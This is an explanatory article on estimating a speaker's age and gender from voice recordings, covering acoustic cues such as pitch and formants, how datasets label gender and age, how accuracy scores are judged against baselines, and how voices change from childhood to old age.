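# Inferring a speaker's age and gender from the voice: acoustic cues, reliability and privacy

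## What is guessed from a voice, and how a guess is scored

Age and gender estimation from speech means judging from a recording how old a speaker is and whether the speaker is male or female. Software that does this relies mostly on how high the voice is, how it resonates, and how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, trace benchmarks for age estimation back to 2010, when the speech conference Interspeech ran a contest on what speech conveys besides words. Their concern is child safety, since young children tend to talk to AI products rather than type, but the same software also works on people who don't know it is running.

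### Sex, gender, age and their labels

"Age" and "gender" each cover more than one thing, and a system can be right about one of them and wrong about another. Sex refers to biological attributes such as chromosomes and genitals. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, non-binary (outside those two categories) or something else. Apparent gender is what a voice sounds like to a person or program listening to it. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) draw these distinctions for speech research in *Beyond the binary*, and argue that nobody can determine a speaker's gender identity from the voice and that the only way to learn it is to ask.

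A recording gives direct evidence only of apparent gender, not of sex or gender identity. Puberty with testosterone tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal folds, which lowers the voice. Sanchez and colleagues point out that the people who go through it include most cisgender men (men whose identity matches the sex assigned to them at birth), some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people. Because sex, identity and apparent gender coincide for most speakers, a program can score well against any of them, and a high score does not show which one it is tracking.

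Age can also mean two things. Chronological age is the time since birth, and apparent age is how old a voice sounds. If a 60-year-old woman sounds 45 to everyone who hears her, a program that guesses 45 is right about her apparent age but 15 years off her chronological age. Whether the guess is scored as an error depends on which age the recording is labeled with.

Labels come from the speaker, from a human annotator or from another program. Most datasets label gender only as male or female. Sanchez and colleagues cite LibriSpeech (speech recognition), IEMOCAP (emotion recognition) and aGender (age and gender recognition) as examples. Common Voice, a collection of recordings donated by volunteers, gave its English donors the same two options in 2021. By early 2024 it had added "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say".

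Some datasets use models to label a speaker's age and gender instead of asking the speaker. In *Emilia2* (2026), a large collection for training speech generators, classifiers assign the gender, and a "perceived age band" comes from the median of two age-estimating networks plus a separate check for children's voices. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of podcast transcripts, also uses sex and age labels inferred by models. Three people judged 50 recordings for each trait, and the majority agreed with the model 98% of the time on sex but only 64% on age. A score against labels like these measures how often two programs agree, so if both take a hoarse 30-year-old for 50, the guess counts as correct.

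The score also depends on the age bands, which can differ between projects. *Emilia2* puts everyone from 18 to 42 in one band and starts another at 43, whereas the scoring prompt in *VidAudio-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated audio, has a single adult band from 18 to 59. If a program guesses that a 45-year-old is 25, the guess is wrong under the first scheme and right under the second.

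Using only two gender labels can hide a program's errors. In an invented sample of 1,000 speakers, 20 identify as neither men nor women. Researchers who allow only two labels must either exclude those 20 or assign them a label that doesn't fit. If they exclude them and the program labels the other 980 correctly, they will report 100% accuracy. Run on all 1,000, the same program would give 20 people a label they reject, but the report would not include those errors.

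Sanchez and colleagues read 107 Interspeech papers on sex or gender from 2013 to 2023 and found that 92 used only two categories and 79 never defined the term. Scarce data partly explains the use of two categories. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) used speakers' self-declared gender but included only "She" and "He" because so little recorded speech from non-binary people exists. A third option is easy to add to a test. *VidAudio-Bench* uses a prompt for "apparent gender presentation" and accepts "ambiguous" as an answer.

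### From the lungs to the lips

*Voice Acoustics*, an online introduction from the University of New South Wales, divides speech into a source of sound and a filter that shapes it. The lungs push air up through the larynx, or voice box, and between the vocal folds, two bands of muscular tissue that muscles hold close together. Air pressure from below forces the folds apart, and their elasticity, helped by changes in the air pressure between them, brings them back. This happens over a hundred times a second, too fast for the muscles to drive each movement. Each opening lets out a puff of air, and the rapid series of puffs makes a buzz.

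The buzz of the vocal folds contains a lowest frequency and harmonics at two, three, four times that frequency and so on. It travels through the vocal tract, the passage of throat and mouth some 15 to 20 centimetres long, whose shape strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The sound leaves through the lips, and how wide they open also changes it. Treating the buzz as a source and the vocal tract as a separate filter is a simplification, since each affects the other a little, but it explains most of what follows.

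Three measurements describe the outcome:

- **Fundamental frequency (F0)** is how many times a second the vocal folds open and close, in hertz, and listeners hear it as pitch. It goes up at the end when someone turns "You're leaving" into a question.
- **A formant** is a resonance of the vocal tract, which shows up as a broad peak in the spectrum of speech. Hold one note while sliding from "ee" to "ah", and the pitch stays put while the formants move. The average distance between neighbouring formants, the formant spacing, shrinks as the tract gets longer, so it carries information about the speaker's body.
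- **Spectral energy** is how the loudness of a voice spreads over low and high frequencies. Turning down the treble on a radio makes a newsreader sound muffled for this reason.

The acoustic cues in a voice can weaken or disappear separately. In a whisper the vocal folds do not vibrate, so there is no fundamental frequency (F0), but the moving air still excites the resonances of the vocal tract, and listeners can still recognize the vowels. In a breathy voice the folds never quite close, and the high harmonics fade quickly. A traditional telephone line passes only about 300 to 4,000 hertz, which removes or weakens the F0 of most speakers, yet callers still hear the pitch because the ear can recover it from the spacing between harmonics. Software that looks only for the lowest strong frequency could badly misjudge the pitch on such a call.

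Anatomy alone does not determine any of the three. Speakers change F0 with muscle tension and lung pressure, and UNSW notes that they can shift their resonances by rounding the lips or by raising or lowering the larynx. A recording therefore reflects both the speaker's body and their speaking habits.

### From a recording to an answer

A spectrogram is a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and darker or brighter patches mark stronger sound. A program makes it by sliding a short window along the recording and measuring the energy at each frequency inside the window. A recording of T samples gives ⌊(T − W)/H⌋ + 1 windows, where W is the length of the window and H is the step between windows. For example, one second of sound recorded at 16,000 samples per second gives 98 windows if W is 400 and H is 160. In a spectrogram with fine frequency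 detail, the harmonics of a voice appear as thin, evenly spaced lines, and the formants appear as broad bands across them that bend as the vowels change.

A program can measure F0 and formants directly and compare them with typical values. Neural networks usually turn the recording into an embedding instead, which is a list of numbers from which a classifier can predict traits. In *VoxKnesset* (2026), a study of Hebrew speech, a network called WavLM-Large converts each ten-second segment into 1,024 numbers. No single number has to represent pitch or age. A formula multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the products. For age, the total is the estimate in years, and for gender, the program checks which side of a threshold the total falls on.

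Speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a voice, carry traces of age and gender even when the network, such as ECAPA-TDNN, is trained to tell one speaker from another. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that a weighted sum of these numbers is often enough to predict gender, while age tends to need a more complicated formula.

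An audio language model is a large language model that takes in sound directly, without first turning speech into text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction in *HearSay Benchmark*. An audio encoder converts the recording into a sequence of embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A second component splits the user's written question into small pieces and converts each into an embedding of the same length. The system joins the two sequences end to end, and the language model produces its reply one piece at a time, each depending on the joined sequence and the reply so far. Because the model writes free text instead of picking from a fixed set of labels as a classifier does, it can answer "a woman in her thirties", give reasons, or decline.

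### Sound and words

A recording of speech contains the words as well as the sound of the voice. "I collected my first pension payment yesterday" reveals a good deal about the speaker's age even in writing. A correct guess from a recording is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the sound, and researchers have several ways to test whether it did.

The simplest method is to give the model only a transcript. Wang and colleagues do this as a control, and Stewart and colleagues give models the same children's speech as audio and as text. Tsaprazlis and colleagues use only transcripts, and find a modest signal for sex and almost none for age. Transcripts also matter because, according to Stewart and colleagues, voice products built on language models transcribed speech and passed on only the text until about 2024, and many still do. These products can base guesses about a user only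 on the words.

Another design keeps the voice the same and changes the topic. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine themes, without any gendered reference to the speaker. One male and one female synthetic voice in each language read all of them aloud. A judgment of gender based on the sound should not change with the theme, but every model's judgment did. I find this the neatest of the designs, if only because it needs no correct answer about anyone's gender, only two recordings that differ in one respect.

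### Scores and their baselines

A score means little without a baseline, the score that some method with no access to the voice would get on the same recordings.

Accuracy is the share of recordings on which the guess matches the label. In a hypothetical sample of 90 men and 10 women, a program that always answers "male" is 90% accurate. A program that correctly identifies 81 of the men and 9 of the women is also 90% accurate, even though its answers depend on the voice.

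The two programs differ in recall, the share of a class's members that a program labels correctly. The program that always answers "male" has a recall of 100% for men and 0% for women, an average of 50%, while the other has 90% for both. Averaging over classes gives the ten women as much weight as the ninety men, so any program that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% with two classes, or 20% with five age bands. Real systems can come close to this. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), the audio language model Voxtral labelled about 93% of female voices and 11% of male voices correctly on one test set, an average of 52%.

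The usual measure for age in years is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error, whether the guess is too high or too low. Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the guesses rise and fall with the true ages. R² compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the sample's average age. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. Here are five invented speakers and three invented programs.

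| True age | Always "40" | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| 40 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| **MAE (years)** | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| **Correlation (r)** | none | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| **R²** | 0 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

Program B ranks the speakers perfectly, but its guesses are still worse than the constant answer. Correlation does not measure how far off the guesses are. Program A halves the baseline error.

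The baseline also depends on the ages in the sample. If the five invented speakers were 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44, always answering "40" would miss by only 2.4 years on average, so an MAE of 6 would be very poor. When Stewart and colleagues tested children aged 5 to 10, one model's guesses had a correlation of .54 with true age and an MAE of 1.5 years, but answering "7" for every child would have given an MAE of 1.1. A small sample can also produce a fairly high correlation by chance. The usual check, which they ran, is to shuffle the true ages among the speakers many times and see how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high.

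Some researchers instead count a guessed age as correct if it is within five years of the true age. Under that rule, a program that always answers "35" is right only about people aged 30 to 40. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) uses this rule and reports that the models' guesses clustered between 30 and 39.

The refusal rate is the share of questions that a model declines to answer, and it can distort every other score. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 80 and answers 18 of the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy is 90% if refusals are excluded and 18% if they are included. Wang and colleagues divide by all questions, whereas Stewart and colleagues exclude refusals from their main rates, so their figures are not directly comparable, even on similar tasks.

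Refusal rates also need a baseline. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions about gender but also declines 38 of 100 questions about which language the speaker is using, its refusals may have nothing to do with privacy. When one model refused every yes-or-no question about children's ages, Stewart and colleagues could not rule out that the model had never received the audio.

A model can also give a confident answer that has no basis in the recording. To detect this, Wang and colleagues send the model an empty recording, ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a hypothetical model answers "male" to silence 70 times out of 100, then 70% accuracy on a sample of men is no evidence that it used their voices.

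## Measurements of pitch, resonance and spectral energy by sex and age

Men's and women's voices differ mainly because the vocal folds, which set the pitch, and the vocal tract, which sets the resonances, grow to different sizes at puberty. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* (Cartei, Cowles and Reby, 2012) gives the length of the vocal folds as about 16 millimetres in men and 10 in women. Longer folds vibrate more slowly, so pitch (F0) is about 120 Hz in men and 200 Hz in women. The vocal tract is about 18 centimetres long in men and 15 in women, partly because men are about 7% taller on average and partly because the male larynx drops lower in the neck at puberty.

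Fold length explains only part of the difference in pitch. According to Cartei and colleagues, F0 is inversely proportional to the square root of fold length. By that rule, folds 60% longer would lower a 200 Hz voice to about 158 Hz, still well above 120 Hz. Mass and tension presumably account for the rest. *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism* (He, Tang and Xian, 2026) lists both alongside length as influences on F0. A thick, slack guitar string likewise gives a lower note than a thin, tight one of the same length. Mass and tension can keep changing after the folds have stopped growing, so an adult's pitch can drift with age.

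### The vocal tract as a tube

The simplest model of the vocal tract is a tube of even width, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Air in such a tube resonates at wavelengths of four times the tube's length, four thirds of it, four fifths of it and so on. The frequency of the nth formant is therefore

F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L

where L is the length of the tube and c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres a second in the warm, humid air of the vocal tract. Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, use the same model for animals from deer to alligators.

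The first formant is 350 / (4 × 0.18), or 486 Hz, for an 18-centimetre tract and 583 Hz for a 15-centimetre tract. Neighbouring formants are c/2L apart, or 972 Hz for the longer tract and 1,167 Hz for the shorter one. The table compares these predictions with the averages that Cartei and colleagues measured from 17 male and 14 female students speaking nine English vowels in their normal voices.

| | Tube of 18 cm | Men, measured | Tube of 15 cm | Women, measured |
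|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formant (Hz) | 486 | 473 | 583 | 648 |
| Second formant (Hz) | 1,458 | 1,620 | 1,750 | 1,925 |
| Third formant (Hz) | 2,431 | 2,609 | 2,917 | 2,917 |
| Fourth formant (Hz) | 3,403 | 3,509 | 4,083 | 4,090 |
| Formant spacing (Hz) | 972 | 1,022 | 1,167 | 1,182 |

The model's predictions are all within about 11% of the measured values, which is good for such a crude model. It can also be used to estimate vocal tract length from the resonances. Dividing the speed of sound, c, by twice the measured spacing between resonances gives a length of 17.1 centimetres for the men and 14.8 for the women. Software can estimate the length of a stranger's vocal tract from a recording in the same way.

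The tongue, jaw and lips narrow the vocal tract in different places for each vowel, which moves the formants. The first two formants are far apart in "beet" and close together in "bought". An estimate of tract length from one vowel can therefore be badly wrong, but an average over many vowels comes close to the value for a tube of even width.

Resonance is hardest to measure in the highest voices, because a formant shows up only where the voice produces sound for the vocal tract to strengthen. The harmonics of a 120 Hz voice are 120 Hz apart, and those of a child's 300 Hz voice are 300 Hz apart. If a formant falls between two widely spaced harmonics, software has little sound from which to locate it.

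### How far pitch and resonance separate men from women

He and colleagues recorded 40 women and 40 men, about 20 years old on average, reading a passage in Mandarin, and took each person's median F0 over the reading. The women's F0 was 97.5 Hz higher on average, about four times the within-sex standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. If F0 follows a bell curve in both groups, a program that classifies everyone above the midpoint between the two averages as female and everyone below it as male would be right about 98% of the time.

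Formant spacing was a weaker single cue to sex than pitch in these recordings, although a program can combine the spacings of several vowels. The difference in spacing between the sexes was 196 Hz for "ee", 154 Hz for "oo" and 66 Hz for "ah", though the data for "ah" were also compatible with no difference. The same halfway rule would be right about 85%, 82% and 65% of the time.

Neither measurement predicts a speaker's height well. Within each sex, taller people in this sample had slightly lower F0, but the correlations (−0.10 for men and −0.21 for women) were too weak to distinguish from zero. Formant spacing was slightly more closely related to height, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.33. Sex alone explained 84% of the variation in F0, and adding height explained almost nothing more. Winter, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the frequency code*, likewise conclude from earlier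 research that formants track body size among adults of the same sex and F0 does not. They put women's F0 about 70% above men's on average, with overlapping ranges. A 7% difference in height between the sexes could hardly produce that gap, so a program that sorts people by pitch is detecting the effects of puberty on the larynx.

*Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* (Glover and Duhamel, 2022) tested whether smokers could record themselves at home well enough for software to measure damage to their voices. The researchers sent recorders to 49 adult smokers in New Zealand, and 31 returned recordings in time: 16 women aged 24 to 63, 13 men aged 19 to 81, and two non-binary people in the 20–30 age range who were at different stages of hormone treatment. The researchers measured F0 in one vowel, taken from "path" in a passage read aloud, from "car"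 or "start" in earlier phone interviews, and from a held "ah".

| Speech | Women's F0 (SD) | Men's F0 (SD) | Halfway point | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | 189 Hz (29) | 123 Hz (28) | 156 Hz | about 88% |
| Held "ah" | 195 Hz (28) | 134 Hz (41) | 165 Hz | about 81% |
| Phone interview | 171 Hz (36) | 133 Hz (42) | 152 Hz | about 69% |

The last column is calculated from the study's averages and again assumes bell curves. For the read speech, the halfway point between the women's and men's averages is 156 Hz, which is 33 Hz from each. That distance is 1.15 standard deviations for the women and 1.18 for the men, so about 87% of the women's values should lie above the halfway point and 88% of the men's below it. In the phone interviews, the halfway point is only 19 Hz from each average, about half a standard deviation, and the figures drop to 70% and 67%, compared with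 50% for guessing.

Several things could explain why pitch worked less well here than in the Mandarin recordings. F0 rises and falls within every sentence, so one vowel represents a speaker's pitch less reliably than the median of a whole passage. The New Zealand speakers also covered a much wider range of ages. Smoking tends to lower F0, and one earlier study found this especially in young women, which would bring the two groups closer together.

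The two non-binary speakers had an average F0 of 157 Hz in the read speech, within 1 Hz of the halfway point. However, the standard deviation was 51 Hz across at most four readings, so some readings were probably well above the threshold and others well below it.

Phone recordings distorted the formants even more than the pitch. The women's third formant averaged 2,764 Hz on the recorder but 1,855 Hz in the phone interviews, which was lower than the men's average on either device. Glover and Duhamel suspect that electronic interference caused the distortion. A program using the phone values would have estimated longer vocal tracts for the women than for the men.

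### Breath, roughness and the balance of energy

Pitch and formants leave out much of what makes a voice recognisable as young, old, clear or hoarse. Several other measurements describe how regularly the vocal folds vibrate and how the sound's energy is distributed across frequencies.

**Spectral tilt** is how quickly the energy of a voice falls off as frequency rises. A voice with a steep tilt sounds soft and muffled, while one with a shallow tilt sounds bright or pressed. A simpler, related measure is high-frequency energy, the share of the sound's energy above a chosen frequency. Both depend partly on breathiness, which weakens the upper harmonics but also adds hiss.

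The **harmonics-to-noise ratio** compares the energy in the regular harmonics with the energy in the irregular remainder, in decibels. At 20 decibels, the harmonics have a hundred times as much energy as the remainder. Glover and Duhamel cite an average of 23.9 decibels for healthy voices and a value below 7 decibels as a sign of disease. Some researchers report the inverse, a noise-to-harmonics ratio, in which a higher number means a noisier voice.

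**Jitter** is how much the length of one vibration differs from that of the next, and **shimmer** is the same measure for loudness. In a 200 Hz voice each vibration lasts 5 milliseconds, so 1% jitter means neighbouring vibrations differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average. Listeners tend to hear large values as roughness.

**Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients** summarise the overall shape of the spectrum in a dozen or so numbers. A program adds up the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, narrow at the bottom and wide at the top to imitate human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each. It then describes the resulting curve as a sum of cosine waves. With M bands and energy E_m in band m, the kth coefficient is

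c_k = Σ log(E_m) · cos[πk(m − ½)/M]

with the sum running over all the bands. The first coefficient compares the low bands with the high ones, so it follows the tilt, and later ones follow the bumps that formants make. A longer vocal tract moves every bump at once and changes many coefficients together. No single coefficient stands for sex or age, and a classifier has to learn which combinations matter.

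Evidence on sex differences in jitter and noise is more limited than for pitch. *How does our voice change as we age?* (Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of healthy people over 50 and pooled measurements from 1,475 of them. Men had noisier voices and more absolute jitter. Part of the jitter difference arises because absolute jitter is measured in units of time and men's vibrations last longer. Jitter of 1% is 83 microseconds at 120 Hz but 50 microseconds at 200 Hz. For younger adults, phoneticians have more often described women's voices as the breathier ones.

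Age has a clearer effect, but only late in life. In the same meta-analysis, people in their eighties had more jitter and shimmer than people in their sixties and, on some measures, more than people in their seventies. Rojas and colleagues caution that differences in equipment and incomplete descriptions of participants made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

Schultz, Rojas and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-sectional Study of Perceptual and Acoustic Voice Characteristics in Healthy Aging*, asked 150 people aged 50 to 92 to hold a vowel. Older speakers had more turbulence in the voice and more energy at low frequencies relative to high ones. When the researchers controlled for hearing loss, the balance of low and high energy no longer predicted age, but unevenness in loudness did. People who hear themselves less well may control their voices differently, or hearing loss and age may rise so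 closely together that controlling for one leaves little variation in the other.

Recording conditions can easily affect voice measurements more than age does. Santos and Brasolotto, in *Vocal characteristics of men and women aged 50 years and older*, measured 161 Brazilians and found average jitter of 0.81% in men in their fifties, 0.95% in their sixties and 1.55% in their seventies. The differences were not statistically significant, and the women showed no such rise. In the New Zealand recordings, largely the same group of people had jitter of 0.54% when holding a vowel, 1.10% when reading and 1.49% on the phone. The gap between holding a vowel and speaking on the phone was larger than the gap between Brazilian men in their fifties and seventies. Smokers also tend to have more jitter and shimmer than non-smokers, so a 45-year-old smoker on a poor phone line could easily have measurements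 typical of an elderly speaker. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a 2026 review of the ageing larynx, describes findings on roughness, noise and spectral balance that vary with sex, task, software and recording conditions.

### Childhood and puberty

Before puberty, boys and girls have much the same vocal anatomy, yet boys speak with lower formants. Cartei and colleagues take this as a sign that children learn to sound like boys or girls, perhaps by pushing the lips forward or lowering the larynx. If so, part of the difference in resonance between men and women is probably learned too.

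Pitch changes more at puberty than at any other time of life. In *Seven and up*, Fouquet, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) measured the change with the *Up Series*, a British television documentary that has filmed the same people every seven years since 1964. They used 257 clips, totalling about 52 minutes, of the ten men in the series between the ages of 7 and 56. Average F0 fell by 105 Hz between 7 and 14 and by another 63 Hz between 14 and 21. The total fall, from roughly 285 Hz to 117 Hz, is about an octave and a quarter. In girls, according to the review *Hearing the physical condition*, pitch falls by about a third of an octave, which would lower a 250 Hz voice to about 198 Hz.

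Age in years is a poor guide to how far a teenager's voice has changed. At 14, the boys in the series averaged about 180 Hz, but individuals ranged from 110 to 230 Hz, and only four had finished the drop in pitch. Two boys in the same school class can differ in pitch as much as a typical man and a typical woman. *Identifying Voice Individuality Unaffected by Age-Related Voice Changes during Adolescence*, a study of Japanese voice actors, uses age 20 as the end of growth for the vocal folds and 21 for the vocal tract, in both sexes.

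Boys who were high-pitched for their age at 7 tended to become high-pitched men. F0 at 7 accounted for between 37% and 64% of the differences in F0 among the men at later ages, from 21 to 56. The sample of ten people is small, but the finding bears on how well software can guess age, because a program analysing a stranger's voice has no measurement of that person's childhood F0.

### Adulthood and menopause

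*Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set of measurements, taken from 12,901 people in Iceland, aged 18 to 93, who were recorded reading aloud. Women's F0 fell by about 0.8 Hz a year, from 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz at 60, and then stayed level. Men's stayed at 124 Hz until about 60, so average pitch is almost no help in estimating a man's age between about 20 and 60. Men's F0 in the *Up Series* was also stable from 28 on, apart from a small rise at 28 itself, which Fouquet and colleagues tentatively link to marriage and fatherhood.

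Women's pitch changes with age, but it varies so much between women that it gives a poor estimate of age. Among the women whom Cartei and colleagues recorded, the standard deviation of F0 was 23 Hz. A 30-year-old woman could easily speak 23 Hz lower than the average for her age, and a program that used only F0 and the Icelandic trend would put her at about 59. Gisladottir and colleagues also found that people with two copies of a common genetic variant speak about 4.2 Hz higher than people with none, which is as much as pitch falls in five years of ageing.

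Smaller samples do not always show even this trend. *Vocal Age Disguise*, a study of how people fake their age, also measured the natural voices of 18 women and 18 men. The women averaged 200 Hz at ages 20 to 25, 199 Hz at 40 to 45 and 191 Hz at 60 to 65. The men averaged 113, 122 and 114 Hz, so their pitch was highest in the middle group. Speaking rate may carry some information that pitch does not. The youngest women spoke 4.2 syllables a second and the oldest 3.5, with most of the difference between the middle and oldest groups.

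Menopause is a likely cause of any sudden mid-life change in women's voices, but the measured effect is small. According to the review *Effect of sex hormones on human voice physiology*, the fall in oestrogen leaves women with relatively more androgens, the hormones that deepen men's voices at puberty, and the vocal folds can thicken and swell. *What Voice-Related Metrics Change With Menopause?* (Lã and Ardura Martínez, 2022) pooled eight studies and found that F0 in speech was 0.94 semitones lower after menopause than before, or about 11 Hz for a 200 Hz voice. Jitter, shimmer and noise did not differ. Lã and Ardura Martínez consider the drop too small to notice, but 11 Hz is more than the smallest noticeable difference in voice pitch, which Fouquet and colleagues put at about 5 Hz.

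It is also unclear how much of the drop, if any, is due to menopause. The eight studies compared different women, and those past menopause are older. If the two groups were 14 years apart, the steady Icelandic decline would produce the whole 11 Hz drop.

### The same voices decades apart

Comparing young and old people mixes the effects of ageing with other differences between generations. Recordings of the same person over decades avoid this problem. *Vocal aging effects on F0 and the first formant* (Reubold, Harrington and Kleber, 2010) compares BBC archive recordings of five well-known speakers, including Margaret Thatcher and Queen Elizabeth II, each at two points 29 to 35 years apart. F0 and the first formant fell overall, though F0 hardly changed in one speaker and the first formant hardly changed in another. The second and third formants showed no consistent change.

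If the vocal tract had lengthened with age, the second and third formants should have fallen too, because in the tube formula a longer tract lowers every formant in the same proportion. Reubold and colleagues suggest instead that speakers lower the first formant to keep its distance from a falling F0, which helps to keep their vowels sounding the same. To check that the fall in the first formant was not a measuring error, they artificially raised and lowered the pitch of the Queen's vowels and measured the formant again. It shifted a little, but not in the way it had over the decades. Koenig got a different result from four women recorded in 2005 and again in 2015. All four had lower formants in 2015, possibly because the larynx had sunk and lengthened the tract. Their voices had also become less breathy, whereas the studies that Rojas and colleagues reviewed describe older voices as breathier.

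Reubold and colleagues followed two of the BBC speakers over about half a century. The Queen's F0 in her Christmas broadcasts was about 300 Hz in 1952, 260 in 1960 and 210 in 2002. Between 1952 and 1960 it fell about six times as fast as the Icelandic average. Ageing is unlikely to explain all of that drop in a woman around 30, and a change in how she delivered the broadcasts probably contributed. Her pitch also kept falling after she turned 60, when the average Icelandic woman's had levelled off.

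The journalist Alistair Cooke's F0 fell by about 0.4% a year until he was 87 and then rose by almost 3% a year. His F0 therefore passed through the same values before and after that low point, so a program could not tell from F0 alone which side of it he was on. Cooke also changed his accent several times in his life (Acoustics Today, 2017), so his recordings do not isolate the effect of ageing.

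### Old age

Cooke's late rise is an extreme case of a pattern common in men. In the Icelandic data, men's F0 rose by about 0.6 Hz a year after 60, reaching about 136 Hz at 90. The data included few people of that age, so the true average could be anywhere from 128 to 145 Hz. Rojas and colleagues also found higher F0 in people in their eighties than in people in their sixties.

Changes in vocal fold tissue may explain why voices change with age. In larynges from cadavers, according to *The Effect of Oxidative Stress on the Human Voice*, older vocal folds have thick bundles of collagen, fewer or disordered elastic fibres and less hyaluronic acid, which holds water. The soft outer layer becomes thinner and stiffer, and in rats the muscle beneath it wastes away. Thin, stiff folds should vibrate faster, like a tightened string, and less regularly. Men's androgen levels decline gradually with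 age, whereas women's hormones change abruptly at menopause, which may be why men's and women's voices age so differently.

Men's and women's voices move closer together in pitch with age. In Iceland, the average difference is about 99 Hz among people in their twenties and about 61 Hz at age 90. If pitch had a standard deviation of 25 Hz within each sex at both ages, a threshold halfway between the male and female averages would correctly identify the sex of about 98% of the young speakers and 89% of the old ones.

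## Listening experiments: which cues people use and how well they do

People are very good at hearing whether an adult is a man or a woman. Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*, played recordings of 208 speakers to listeners recruited in Poland, 429 of whom judged sex. These listeners were right 95% of the time from a single vowel and 99% of the time from a short greeting. We can't tell from these figures whether they relied on pitch or resonance. Researchers separate the two by altering recordings so that one cue changes while the others stay fixed.

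### Moving one cue at a time

The usual technique is resynthesis. A program first speeds up a recording by, for example, 10%, which raises every frequency in it by 10%, including the pitch and formants. It then cuts the sound into short overlapping pieces, roughly one for each vibration of the vocal folds, and lays them out at their original spacing. This restores the original pitch and length but leaves the formants 10% higher, because they depend on the shape of each piece rather than the spacing. The result sounds as if the same person had a shorter vocal tract.

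Children's voices are a good test of cues other than pitch, because boys and girls speak at much the same pitch before puberty, yet adults can usually tell them apart. Cartei and Reby (2013), in *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, recorded two boys and two girls aged eight reading seven short words such as "bed" and "duck". They set the pitch of every voice to a flat 260 Hz and shifted the formants in steps of 2%, which gave 16 versions of each child's voice. Formant spacing ran from about 1,130 to 1,540 Hz, equivalent to vocal tracts of 15.5 to 11.4 centimetres, which is about the range found in children aged 5 to 12. A group of 252 psychology students heard all 64 recordings and chose "male" or "female" for each.

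The share of "female" answers followed an S-shaped curve, which Cartei and Reby fitted with a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + b₀ · b₁ˣ)

Here p is the share of "female" answers and x is the version number, from 1 for the lowest formants to 16 for the highest. For the boys' voices b₀ was 127 and b₁ was 0.65, and for the girls' voices they were 17.4 and 0.67. Each 2% step therefore cut the odds of a "male" answer by about a third. If listeners were evenly split on a boy's voice, one step up would bring "female" answers to about 61%, and four steps to about 85%.

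Listeners called fewer than 10% of the boys' recordings female at the bottom of the range and 76% to 85% at the top, so changing resonance alone was enough to make most of them sound female. The halfway point was near 1,400 Hz for the boys and 1,300 Hz for the girls. At the same pitch and formant spacing, listeners were therefore still more likely to call a girl's recording female. They must have used some cue that resynthesis leaves unchanged, perhaps the way the children pronounced particular vowels. With only two children of each sex, though, the difference may be peculiar to these four voices.

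The students then rated the same recordings on a seven-point scale from "masculine boy" to "feminine girl". Their ratings rose almost linearly with formant frequency, with no jump at the point where answers in the two-button task had switched from "male" to "female". Listeners seem to hear a continuum, even when the task allows only two answers.

### Why pitch usually wins in adults

Pitch and formants both differ between adult men and women, and in most experiments listeners rely more on pitch to judge a speaker's sex. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* (Lavan, Domone and colleagues, 2018) reviews several of these experiments. In 1976, Lass and colleagues removed the pitch by using whispered vowels, and removed the formants from other vowels by filtering out the higher frequencies. Listeners judged sex less accurately without pitch than without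 formants. Honorof and Whalen had speakers produce vowels across their own natural pitch range, and listeners tended to hear the highest as female and the lowest as male, regardless of who was speaking.

*Speaker-Sex Discrimination for Voiced and Whispered Vowels at Short Durations* (Smith, 2016) puts the smallest difference listeners can detect at about 2% for pitch and 8% for vocal tract length. By a rough calculation, average F0s of 130 Hz for men and 220 Hz for women are about 27 such steps apart. Men's formants are about 15% lower than women's, which is only about two steps in vocal tract length.

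Resonance has one advantage over pitch, which is that listeners can use it sooner. A listener needs at least two vibrations of the vocal folds to hear a pitch, or about 15 milliseconds for a 130 Hz voice. Smith cut vowels from four men and four women down to between 8 and 60 milliseconds and played them to 20 listeners. For normally voiced vowels, the listeners reached 75% correct in judging gender at about 11 milliseconds, which for a typical man is before any pitch can be heard. Smith proposes that listeners start with the formants and switch to pitch once the sound is long enough for them to hear it.

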